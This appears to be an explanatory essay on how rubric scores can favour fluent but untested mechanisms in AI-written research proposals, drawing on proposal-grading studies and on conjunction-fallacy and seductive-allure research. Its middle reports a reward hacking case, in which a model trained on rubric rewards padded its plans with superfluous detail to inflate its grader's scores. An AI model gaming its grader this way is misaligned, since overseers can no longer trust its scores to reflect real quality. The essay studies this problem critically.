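# How grading rubrics can reward plausible but untested mechanisms in AI-generated scientific proposals

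## Proposals, mechanisms and grading rubrics

A research proposal states a question, a hypothesis and a plan for testing it before the work begins. AI systems now write such proposals in large numbers. Because experiments are slow and expensive, people or other AI systems often score the proposals first against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Much of what they score is the mechanism, the chain of causes that supposedly produces an observed effect. A detailed, fluent mechanism can earn points even when nobody has made an observation that could have shown it to be wrong.

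In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, for example, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that generates hypotheses, how epigenomic changes might contribute to liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Epigenomic changes alter the activity of genes without altering the DNA sequence. The system suggested three drug targets: histone deacetylases (HDACs), enzymes that make the packaging of DNA more compact; DNMT1, an enzyme that attaches heritable chemical marks to DNA; and BRD4, a protein that promotes the reading of genes. For each target, a biologist could give a plausible explanation of how blocking it might keep liver cells from turning into the cells that lay down scar tissue.

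The team then tried drugs against all three in organoids, small laboratory-grown clusters of human liver cells. The HDAC inhibitor and all three BRD4 inhibitors blocked fibrosis at doses that did not harm the cells. The DNMT1 inhibitor did not reduce fibrosis, and its toxicity alone would have ruled out further clinical development. A reader holding only the written accounts would probably have had little to go on in picking out the failure. Nor is the difficulty peculiar to machines. One of the scientists had chosen two further targets from the literature, one of them because drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, and both failed in the same organoids. (The organoids contain no immune cells, so a failure there counts against a mechanism without finishing it off.)

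### What a proposal contains

Proposal formats vary by field. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models plan AI research, uses a template with five parts: an introduction, key literature, methods, an initial experimental design, and a section on resources, compliance and ethics. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) limits each plan to 750 words and instructs the model not to claim any results. The mechanism usually appears in the introduction and in the reasons for each step, while the test of it appears in the experimental design, so an author can explain a mechanism well but design a poor test of it.

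It is reasonable for rubrics to credit mechanisms, because much of what scientists publish explains how things come about. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) sampled papers from high-impact natural-science journals and found that 70.2% offered a mechanism as an explanation. They define a mechanistic hypothesis as one that specifies which processes are at work, how they interact to produce the phenomenon, and under what conditions. In their example, a reaction slows over time despite the presence of a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. A chemist may suppose that molecules are gradually blocking the catalyst's active sites, the spots on its surface where the reaction takes place.

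An experimenter can test a mechanistic account by checking its consequences. In another example from Xie and colleagues, the outcome of a catalytic reaction depends on the concentration of the reactant, the state of the catalyst's surface, the pretreatment of the catalyst and the stage of the reaction. A mechanism implies which way the outcome should move when one of these changes and the other three stay fixed. Xie and colleagues base their scoring on such predictions. They give the text of a hypothesis to a separate language model, which has to infer from the text alone how the outcome will change under conditions that whoever wrote the hypothesis never saw. A program then compares those inferences with the right answers, so elegant wording earns no credit by itself. The benchmark has right answers because its designers built the true mechanism into the data, but a grader assessing a new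 proposal has none to compare against.

### Plausible, sound, novel, true

Plausibility is how well a claim fits what a reader already believes, so it can change when the reader learns something, even though the truth of the claim does not. Rating instructions sometimes blur plausibility and truth. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), raters score a hypothesis on "probability" by judging how believable it sounds, given existing knowledge or its own internal logic. The instruction adds that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive". A rater who follows it measures plausibility. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (2026), a system for generating hypotheses, has a five-point scale for "validness" based on theoretical grounding and feasibility, so an untested idea could get the top score. Four language models and three human experts applied the system's criteria to 72 ideas.

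A proposal is sound if its planned experiments could test the hypothesis and support the intended conclusion. In their guide for human graders, Goel and colleagues write that when the goal is to explain a phenomenon, the sounder plan controls for confounders (other factors that could produce the same result) and yields convincing evidence whether or not the hypothesis holds. A sound proposal can therefore have a false hypothesis. If a proposal pairs an outlandish idea with a good experiment, it is still sound, and carrying it out would probably show that the idea is wrong.

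*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) describes the opposite case, a convincing account with little evidence behind it. Nusrat and Nusrat audited KOSMOS, an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes hypotheses. They checked three of its hypotheses about radiation biology against public data. One was that cells with a stronger baseline capacity for responding to DNA damage would show a stronger response from p53, a gene central to how cells react to such damage. This sounds right because p53 needs upstream signals to activate it. Across four cell lines, however, the correlation was weak and negative (−0.40), and 75.6% of randomly chosen five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but "unsupported" is the safer word with only four cell lines.

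The same audit supported another KOSMOS hypothesis, that the baseline activity of a gene called CDO1 predicts how strongly a certain group of genes switches on after irradiation in breast cancer cells. CDO1 is not an obvious candidate, but the correlation across 16 cell lines was 0.70, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. A second gene that KOSMOS proposed alongside it, OGT, did no better than chance. The result for the remaining hypothesis, a 12-gene signature for predicting relapse after prostate radiotherapy, was uncertain. The signature ranked patients better than most random signatures did, but the difference in risk it identified was unremarkable. Nusrat and Nusrat warn that fluent explanation can hide this sort of unevenness. The mixed results support that warning, although three hypotheses from one system are too few to estimate how often such hypotheses hold up.

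Novelty is independent of all this, since a hypothesis can be true or false whether or not it is new. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also separates importance and feasibility from probability. A cautious hypothesis may be likely but matter little, while a radical one may be improbable but still worth pursuing for what it would change. The paper also requires a valuable hypothesis to be open to a discriminating experiment, one whose expected result differs between rival explanations, and this requirement matters a good deal for grading.

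### How a rubric yields a score

A grader goes through the criteria one at a time and gives a verdict on each, usually yes or no. The grader may be a person or an AI judge, a language model that decides whether the text meets the criterion. The verdicts then go into a weighted sum, the form in which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the score. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1:

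$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is the verdict on it, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Some schemes allow half marks. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which concerns AI systems that search for sources and write long answers, the judge can give 0, 0.5 or 1.

With equal weights, the score is the share of criteria that the text meets. Goel and colleagues score plans this way on ten items, but a plan earns an item only if the judge also finds that the relevant part meets all of seven general guidelines, which include being specific, well justified and free of overlooked flaws. Huang and colleagues take the share of yes verdicts within each of their five sections and then average the sections. This method can weight questions unequally without anyone having chosen the weights. A question in a section of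 four counts for a twentieth of the total, while one in a section of ten counts for a fiftieth.

A rubric can contain presence criteria, which a text meets by including something, such as a named cause or a list of risks, and absence criteria, which it meets by being free of something, such as a false or unsupported claim. A judge can award a presence criterion after finding one passage, but to award an absence criterion the judge has to read everything and know enough to notice what is wrong. The sample questions that Huang and colleagues print are all presence criteria, such as whether the plan cites a certain line of work or describes a certain training method. Goel and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to cover both what a solution must include and what it must avoid, and to leave out anything about final results. That omission is unavoidable when nobody has run the experiment.

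How strictly the judge applies a rubric matters as much as the items in it. On ten plans that people had graded by hand, the best AI judge in *Idea2Plan* matched the human verdicts 91% of the time. Under the stricter scheme of Goel and colleagues, three leading models graded one plan for improving the interpretation of image classifiers, and two gave it 0 out of 10 while the third gave it 6. Part of this difference in agreement probably comes from the task, since checking whether a plan mentions something is easier than judging whether what it mentions is any good. The human experts recruited by Goel and colleagues also tended to do the easier check. Although told to be strict, they usually passed an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly.

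### A worked example

In this invented example, a catalyst in a chemical plant loses activity over several weeks. Two proposals give the same explanation, that by-products of the reaction settle on the catalyst and block its active sites.

Proposal A describes at length how the by-products form, where they settle and how a first layer helps a second stick. It cites earlier work on such deposits. Its method is to track the reactor's output for 200 hours with a gas chromatograph, which measures the composition of a gas. It ends with what lost activity costs industry, a list of risks and a month-by-month timeline.

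Proposal B gives the cause and the steps in a few plain lines. It then names a rival explanation, that heat makes the catalyst's tiny metal particles merge into larger ones, which leaves less surface exposed. To tell the two apart, B proposes holding fresh catalyst at working temperature for the same length of time in an inert gas, with no reactants present, and then measuring its activity with the same instrument. The activity should survive if by-products do the damage, because there are none, but fall if heat does. B states in advance that a full loss of activity in the inert gas would refute its hypothesis. It has no literature review, statement of significance, discussion of risks or timeline.

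The rubric has ten criteria worth one point each.

| Criterion | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Names a cause | 1 | 1 |
| Describes the causal steps | 1 | 1 |
| Names a rival explanation | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a discriminating experiment | 0 | 1 |
| States a refuting result | 0 | 1 |
| Cites prior work | 1 | 0 |
| Names methods | 1 | 1 |
| States significance | 1 | 0 |
| Lists risks | 1 | 0 |
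| Gives a timeline | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **0.7** | **0.6** |

Proposal A scores higher, but its 200 hours of measurements will show only that the output falls. The plant already knew that, and blocked sites and merged particles would explain it equally well. B's author would have learned something, while A's author would finish the project with no better idea of whether the mechanism is right.

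Both proposals offer the same mechanism, and it is untested in both at the time of grading, so the gap of 0.1 cannot reflect a difference in truth. The gap arises because A has four points that B lacks (prior work, significance, risks and timeline), B has three that A lacks, and a plain sum gives a timeline as much weight as a discriminating experiment. Three of the rubric's ten points are for testing, but a proposal can get credit for a causal story without earning them. Scoring the same criteria in groups can reverse the order. A funder has good reason to want a timeline, and a competent chemist might add A's missing experiment within a day of starting, but the score doesn't indicate whether that would happen.

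Another gap is that all ten criteria check only whether a proposal contains a given element. If A had included a sentence announcing an experiment to "discriminate between competing explanations", a lenient judge might have given it the point without working out whether the experiment could tell them apart.

### Uses of the scores

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system from the liver study ranks hypotheses before a laboratory commits to any of them. Its default criteria are plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. AI agents compare hypotheses in a tournament, and the wins and losses produce an Elo rating, as in chess. The rating still comes from judging written hypotheses rather than from experiments, although it isn't a weighted sum. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system spent more computing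 time. Experts who looked at outputs for 11 goals gave them on average 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, which Gottweis and colleagues note are subjective assessments and not ground truth. They also write that laboratory experiments "verified" all of the system's hypotheses, which is hard to reconcile with the DNMT1 result unless the word means only "tested".

Benchmarks use rubrics to compare models, as Huang and colleagues do with 200 research ideas taken from papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Developers also train models on the scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses checklist-style rubrics to train language models in general, and Goel and colleagues do the same for models that write research plans. This training makes a model more likely to write whatever scored well. It can therefore lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without achieving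 what the score was meant to measure.

Funding agencies have long graded research proposals before the work is done. *Risk and Reward in Peer Review* (Wu, 2023) describes the usual procedure in the United States. Reviewers score a proposal on criteria that typically include potential value, novelty, feasibility, expertise and resources; the National Institutes of Health uses a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Each reviewer then gives an overall score, which need not be calculated from the criterion scores. The agency averages the overall scores, ranks the proposals and gives priority to those above a cutoff. These typical criteria do not require a proposal to state what result would refute its hypothesis, though a reviewer is free to mark it down for this omission. Wu is more concerned that reviewers can let feasibility outweigh potential impact, and reports on a pilot in which reviewers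 estimate the probability and value of each expected outcome. The organisers planned to compare those estimates later with the actual outcomes.

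## The case for grading proposals before any experiment

People who favour grading proposals on paper accept that running the experiment would be better. Goel and colleagues, who make the fullest case for grading on paper, write that the ideal evaluation of a plan is to carry it out and observe the results, but they argue that this is impractical in most of science. No simulator can replace a patient. A model that learned medical research by trial and error would waste resources and might hurt people, especially early in training, when many of its plans would be flawed. In a plain-language summary of the 2026 conference version, Goel and colleagues add that experiments can be "expensive, time-taking, and involve human subjects". They also argued, in December 2025, that AI agents struggle to carry out even machine-learning research, which needs only a computer. Coding agents have improved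 so much since then that this is now the weakest part of the argument, though their progress does not make drug trials any shorter.

The second argument is that scientists already judge plans before carrying them out. Goel and colleagues write that researchers can often "critique and identify the shortcomings of research plans before they implement ...". For example, an adviser may notice that a student's plan lacks a control before the experiment begins. The adviser doesn't need to know whether the hypothesis is true, because a missing control is a fault either way, and approving the plan doesn't have to settle that question. Goel and colleagues leave the choice of goal to human researchers, who also refine the plan before anyone acts on it. On this view, a score helps people decide what to read and improve, so it would be unfair to fault it for failing to establish a mechanism.

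### From a published paper to a score

Goel and colleagues base their training method on finished papers. A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, reads a paper and describes up to three insights in it that seem new. For each insight, it writes a research goal stating the problem the researchers originally faced, 15 candidate rubric items, and a reference solution summarising what the researchers did. A second model, Claude-4-Sonnet, cuts the 15 items to ten and picks the best candidate from each paper. The machine-learning collection has 6,872 goals for training and 685 for testing. Two other collections draw on medical papers and on preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

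The model in training, Qwen-3-30B, sees only the goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the same model, which does not change as training proceeds, grades the plan with the rubric and the reference solution in front of it. It has to list the plan's weaknesses first, because graders of this size were otherwise too lenient. Then it takes the rubric items one by one, finds the part of the plan that deals with each, and lists which of the seven general guidelines that part violates. The part must:

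- cover everything in the item
- explain in detail how to do it
- have no overlooked flaws
- justify its choices
- avoid needless cost and effort
- raise no ethical problems
- agree with the rest of the plan

The reward is the plan's rubric score, minus 1 if the plan exceeds the 750-word limit. Goel and colleagues added the limit after early plans grew much longer in training. A longer plan has more chances to address a rubric item, and AI judges also tend to favour longer plans.

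One goal in the test set is to design an automatic way to improve the documentation that language models rely on when using software tools. About half of its ten rubric items repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The others come from the paper. One requires a way to make the model try diverse uses of each tool, and another requires a rule for when to stop revising.

This arrangement is the basis for the claim that checking a plan is easier than writing one. The writer has to think of the stopping rule, while the grader only has to look for it. That is why grades from a copy of the untrained model can improve the model being trained. Tests on a smaller model, Qwen-3-4B, support the claim. Claude-4-Sonnet judged that Qwen-3-4B's plans met 12.0% of rubric items before training and 29.7% after training with the full method. When the grader used in training had the general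 guidelines but no goal-specific rubric, the figure reached only 20.9%.

However, the answer sheet helps more with some checks than with others. Goel and colleagues compared the verdicts of three leading models using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 on whether a plan covered everything in an item, but was only about 0.2 to 0.35 on whether it had overlooked flaws or had justified its choices well. This makes sense, since a rubric drawn from a paper lists what its authors thought of, which can't include the flaws in a plan written later. A grader needs much the same knowledge as the writer to find a flaw in a new causal explanation, and here the grader and writer start out as the same model.

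### How accurate the scores have to be

Goel and colleagues write that their grader's scores "can be imperfect, so long as they are directionally correct for training". This is reasonable because of how the training algorithm uses the scores. For each goal, the model writes eight plans, and the algorithm makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If the grader marks all eight too harshly by the same amount, training is unaffected.

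*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives "directionally correct" an exact meaning for tasks whose answers are simply right or wrong. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, then during training it changes at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

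Here $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. Both are positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the outcome. Errors die out, however slowly, if the grader accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and they take over if it accepts wrong answers more often.

Results from coding suggest that a grader can be quite bad and still be useful. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports the best average score that a model reached when its checker made mistakes at set rates. With 5% of good programs failing and 5% of bad ones passing, the score was 0.892. With both rates at 30% it was 0.869. With both at 50%, where the verdicts are no better than coin tosses, it was 0.781. A checker that was wrong 30% of the time therefore kept about four-fifths of the benefit of a nearly accurate one. (Most of these figures come from a single run, so small differences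 between them mean little.)

*Rubrics as Rewards* provides some evidence closer to rubric grading. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, training on rubric scores beat training on a judge's single overall rating by up to 7% in relative terms. Those questions have known answers, so the gain reflects more correct answers, not just higher scores from the judge. Applying the result to proposals is still an inference.

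A rough estimate suggests that graders of research plans meet the condition. It uses the figures that Goel and colleagues give for individual rubric items and treats the majority verdict of human experts as correct. GPT-5-Thinking accepted only 22% to 29% of the items that the experts accepted, but no more than 5% of those they rejected. Across the three leading models, $J$ is between about 0.2 and 0.4, well above zero. However, these models are stronger than the one that graded plans during training, and the experts also judged the plans without testing them.

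$J$ can be positive on average and still be negative for some kinds of proposal. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies training on automatic checks that let some wrong answers through. It agrees that such checks should not make errors multiply on average, but finds uneven effects. The leak also inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points, so a rising reward was a poor guide to what the model had learned. Similarly, a grader of proposals might separate good plans from bad ones overall, yet prefer a well-told but untested mechanism to a plainer plan with a better experiment. For plans of that kind $J$ would be negative, and training would make them worse. Goel and colleagues do not break down their figures in a way that would show whether this happens.

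### What human experts and AI judges found

The best evidence for the method is a study in which 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans from the trained model with plans from the same model before training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, spending 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. After an annotator in a pilot used a language model to do the work, the team hid instructions in the guidelines to catch anyone who pasted them into a chatbot.

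| What was compared or rated | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against untrained model, machine learning | Human experts | Trained model preferred 70% of the time |
| Trained model against Grok-4-Thinking, machine learning | Human experts | Trained model preferred for 59.6% of goals |
| Quality of rubric items, machine learning | Human experts | 84% rated necessary for a good plan |
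| Rubric score, machine learning | Three AI judges | Rose from 25.6% to 31.4% |
| Rubric score, medicine | Three AI judges | Rose from 39.6% to 45.0% |
| Rubric score, preprints | Three AI judges | Rose from 27.3% to 30.6% |

Only the conference version by Goel and colleagues includes the comparison with Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger model. The relative gains of 12% to 22% that they report come from the last three rows. The largest gain was in machine learning. In medicine, where the cost and safety argument for grading proposals before experiments is strongest, the gain was about 14%, and no human expert checked it.

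The experts favoured the trained model for soundness in 72.5% of comparisons and for meeting the goal's requirements in 77.1%. They favoured it for feasibility, which in this study meant having few unnecessary steps, in only 36.4%. Its average overall score was 7.89 out of 10, against 7.31 before training, a modest improvement to plans that the experts already considered useful.

Goel and colleagues also report that the trained model won 31 to 2 on the goals where all three experts agreed. Experts judging independently would produce a similar split if each had a 70% chance of favouring the trained model on every goal. About 34 of the 100 goals would then go unanimously to the trained model and about 3 to the untrained one. The experts clearly preferred the trained model on average, but the split is little evidence that they agreed on which goals it had handled well.

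The AI judges disagreed more clearly. Each scored plans against rubrics and also compared them side by side, under guidelines like those the experts had used. On medical goals, Claude-4-Sonnet gave the trained model a higher rubric score than the untrained one, 43.5% against 38.8%, but preferred the trained model's plan in only 28.5% of direct comparisons. Its results on preprints were similar. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the trained model in both fields. So even a single judge could find that a plan met more of the rubric and still prefer the other plan.

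The length of training also mattered. The frozen copy's scores rose throughout. Scores from Claude-4-Sonnet, a stronger grader that played no part in the reward, rose with them at first, but the two began to diverge after about 120 steps. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was inflating the frozen copy's scores, an early sign of reward hacking. On cost and effort, Claude-4-Sonnet's scores fell while the frozen copy's rose. The team therefore used the version from step 100.

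I take this as fair evidence that the scores pointed the right way for the first hundred steps or so.

However, the remedy depended on having a stronger grader, which a company training the most capable model does not have. Goel and colleagues accept that human experts would have to take the grader's place. Claude-4-Sonnet was also not a fully independent check, since it had filtered the rubric items and was later one of the three judges.

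### Hindsight and other valid routes

A rubric drawn from a finished paper has an advantage over any reader of a new proposal, because the paper was written after the results were known. If the researchers discovered halfway through that they needed a certain control, the rubric can require that control from the start. The grader can then use some of what the researchers learned without anyone repeating the experiment.

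The drawback is that a paper records only one way to carry out its idea. To account for this, Huang and colleagues told the model that wrote Idea2Plan's rubric questions to ask only for what any plan for the idea should contain, and to treat named datasets and papers as examples. Eight doctoral students and researchers each rated the questions for one paper in their own area, and the section averages ranged from 4.00 to 4.75 out of 5. Each paper had only one rater, so it is unknown whether a second expert would have agreed.

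Their AI judge had 91% agreement with human graders, compared with 52% for random answers, though the ten plans came from only five papers. The benchmark also separates models clearly. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5 scored 62.0% and Phi-4, a much smaller model, scored 19.3%. Length explains part of such differences, since GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both scored higher when allowed to write more, but GPT-5 stayed near the top even when its plans had to be short. These results show that an AI judge can reliably check whether a plan contains the items in a rubric, but they don't establish whether the rubric lists the right items.

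A rubric may sometimes require an analysis that a good plan doesn't need. One idea in the benchmark concerns how much a model's answers get worse under jailbreaks, which are prompts that get it to answer questions it would normally refuse. GPT-5's plan included an optional test of whether jailbreaks do more damage to multi-step reasoning. The rubric required an analysis of how the damage varies with task difficulty, as in the published paper, and the judge decided that the plan didn't include one. The two analyses overlap, and it isn't obvious that a good plan needs the one in the rubric.

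Something similar happened with a plan for Goel and colleagues' tool-documentation goal that accepted a revision only if it raised the success rate by a statistically significant margin. Gemini-2.5-Pro failed the plan on the stopping rule because the plan did not stop once successive versions had become similar. It cited the reference solution as the model to follow, although the grading prompt describes the reference as just one possible approach and allows other valid choices. The experts' ratings suggest how often this problem could arise. They rated 16% of items, or between one and two in a rubric of ten, below "necessary", a band that includes design choices for which a good plan might use an alternative.

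Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, raise the opposite complaint, that many rubric items are too easy to anticipate. They asked a language model which items it could infer from the research goal alone. It identified 31.29% of the items in the machine-learning rubrics of Goel and colleagues, and 34.10% of those in the preprint rubrics. They argue that a model could earn those points by paraphrasing the question. The complaint is partly unfair, because a plan that ignores a stated constraint is a bad plan, and the seven guidelines require a plan to explain how it will meet each constraint. But such items do little to distinguish a thoughtful plan from one that merely meets the stated constraints.

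Wang and colleagues write the question from a paper's goal and background, and base the reference answer on its methods and experiments. This cuts the share of inferable items to 3.73%, but it also ties the rubric more closely to what one team happened to do, so fixing one problem may worsen the other. There is some sign of this in their own tests, where a small model trained on criteria written from the question alone did slightly better than one trained on criteria written using the reference answer. A mixture of both worked best.

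Rubrics of this kind come from research that succeeded well enough to publish, and neither approach addresses this. Goel and colleagues took their machine-learning goals from papers accepted at leading conferences. Plans that looked just as convincing and then failed rarely become papers, so the rubrics contain little about what distinguishes them from plans that worked.

In the tests on the smaller model, the reference solutions, which summarise what the published researchers did, met only 24.1% of the items, compared with 29.7% for the trained model's plans. Goel and colleagues blame vague summaries that left out important details, and they are probably right. If so, the score depends heavily on how fully a plan is written up, and research that worked can score lower than an untested plan.

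The human study cannot show whether the trained model's plans work better in practice, because the experts also judged them without running any experiments. They favoured the trained model on "predicted outcomes" in 73.4% of comparisons, but they were forecasting which plan would lead to better results if someone followed it exactly. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they used preferences in place of outcomes, and consider this a useful proxy for a system meant to assist scientists. That seems right for brainstorming, where a plan is useful if it helps an expert think. The proxy is harder to defend when the score is used to decide which experiment gets funded. Laboratories have at least tested some of the hypotheses from Google's AI co-scientist. Experiments for the 100 machine-learning goals need only computers, so running both plans for even a small sample of those goals would have shown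 how often the experts' forecasts were correct.

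## The case that a plausible mechanism is weak evidence

The case against giving much credit for plausibility is older than AI-written proposals, and most of it comes from probability theory, psychology and medicine. It starts with arithmetic. An account of a mechanism is right only if every link in its causal chain is right. Suppose that a proposal describes five links and that each has a 0.8 probability of being correct. If the links are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the others, the probability that all five are correct is

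$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

A reader who finds every step convincing should therefore still expect the whole account to be wrong about two times in three. Adding a sixth, equally convincing link lowers the probability that the account is right to 0.26. For the probability that all five links hold to reach 0.8, each link would need a probability of about 0.96.

In the catalyst example, a proposal earned a point for describing the causal steps, and a grader who wants detail will probably award that point more readily for six steps than for two. Adding a step can therefore raise the score while lowering the chance that the whole story is true.

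Real links are rarely independent. The general formula multiplies the probability of the first link by the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

$$P(L_1, \dots, L_n) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_n \mid L_1, \dots, L_{n-1})$$

If the five links are either all true or all false, the probability that the whole chain holds can be as high as 0.8. If one link tends to fail when the others hold, it can be as low as 0. Even when the links are dependent, a longer chain can't be more probable than the shorter chain inside it, because no factor in the formula exceeds 1.

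Adding detail does not always make a mechanism less probable. The claim that by-products block a catalyst's active sites already implies that by-products form and that they stick. Writing out those steps adds no new claim and makes the original easier to check. The probability falls only when the author adds something the short version left open, such as a first layer helping a second to stick. The predicted effect may also be real even if the proposed mechanism is wrong, since a drug can work by a route that nobody thought of. The drug's chance of working could therefore be higher than 0.26, which is the probability that the proposed mechanism is right.

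### Why an added cause seems to add support

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often don't do this arithmetic when they judge probabilities. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. Mentioning feminism makes the statement fit Linda's description better but also makes it less likely to be true.

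Statistical training helped only when the problem made the two statements easy to compare. When both appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked them in the wrong order, compared with 89% of undergraduates who had not studied statistics. In a more transparent version, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error. Specialists also made it in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 specialists in internal medicine to rank the possible symptoms of patients such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

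Some of Tversky and Kahneman's other problems involve a mechanism, unlike the Linda problem. In one, Mr F. is a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack at all. In another version, the man over 55 was a different person, Mr G., and the error rate fell to 29%. The two facts were as common as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. This suggests that the causal connection accounted for about half of the errors.

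Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, even though two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about a lawyer who fills in a guessed motive, writing that such additions "can only lower probability". Each forecaster saw only one version. Graders usually do too, because they read the detailed proposal without a bare version to compare it with.

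Tversky and Kahneman found that suggesting a motive tends to make an action seem more probable when the motive explains the action well, is fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind unprompted. In one problem, 171 students ranked possibilities about a businessman under investigation. For about half of them, one possibility was that he had killed an employee. For the rest, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% thought the killing was more likely than the man being a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. Graders look for roughly the same thing, a good explanation they had not thought of, when a rubric asks for hypotheses that are both plausible and novel.

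These problems do not show how common the error is, because Tversky and Kahneman designed them to produce it. The error rate also depends heavily on wording. When they asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When they asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did, and the rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many men were over 55. Critics have since attributed part of the fallacy to language, because "probable" has several everyday meanings. They may well be right, but that is little reassurance to anyone who relies on rubric scores, because graders can read the word just as loosely.

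Tversky and Kahneman write that a hypothesis "must risk refutation to be valuable", and a specific mechanism is easier to refute than a vague one. A rubric can therefore reasonably reward specificity, but it is a mistake to treat those points as a sign that the mechanism is likely to be true.

### Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations

In the conjunction experiments, the added cause was at least relevant. In 2008, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked whether irrelevant material could also make an explanation seem better to readers. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes their design and reports a new test of the idea.

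Participants read about established findings in psychology, each with an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Both kinds sometimes included neuroscience that did nothing to explain the finding. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The irrelevant neuroscience was that brain scans linked the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

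Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among the novices and students but not among the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the addition.

Later work mostly supports a modest version of this result. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild effect among laypeople. They also cite a follow-up in which people preferred explanations containing irrelevant lower-level detail in several sciences, so the effect is not limited to neuroscience. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that length and neuroscience each made explanations more satisfying. The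 failed replications mostly concern images of brain scans. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* found little evidence that such images sway people unduly, and notes that Weisberg and colleagues never tested images. The evidence is stronger for text, which is what a rubric grader reads.

In their own online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. But ratings of good and bad explanations differed surprisingly little, averaging 0.89 and 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. Even some academics in neuroscience gave 2 or 3 points to an explanation that only repeated the finding. In a separate classroom exercise with 887 students, a good explanation scored highest without the neuroscience. However, that exercise used only one finding, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part.

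Applying these results to proposals takes some inference, because the participants rated how satisfying they found an explanation and had no research plan to assess. The results are still a reason to distrust the feeling that an account explains something. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews earlier experiments in which people preferred explanations that were longer or had more causal factors, and notes that satisfaction often has little to do with accuracy.

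Prior beliefs can also affect how people judge a study's soundness. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study. Readers judged the same study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs and poor when it did not. A grader with this bias would credit a plausible mechanism twice, once for plausibility and again for the quality of the experiment.

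### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

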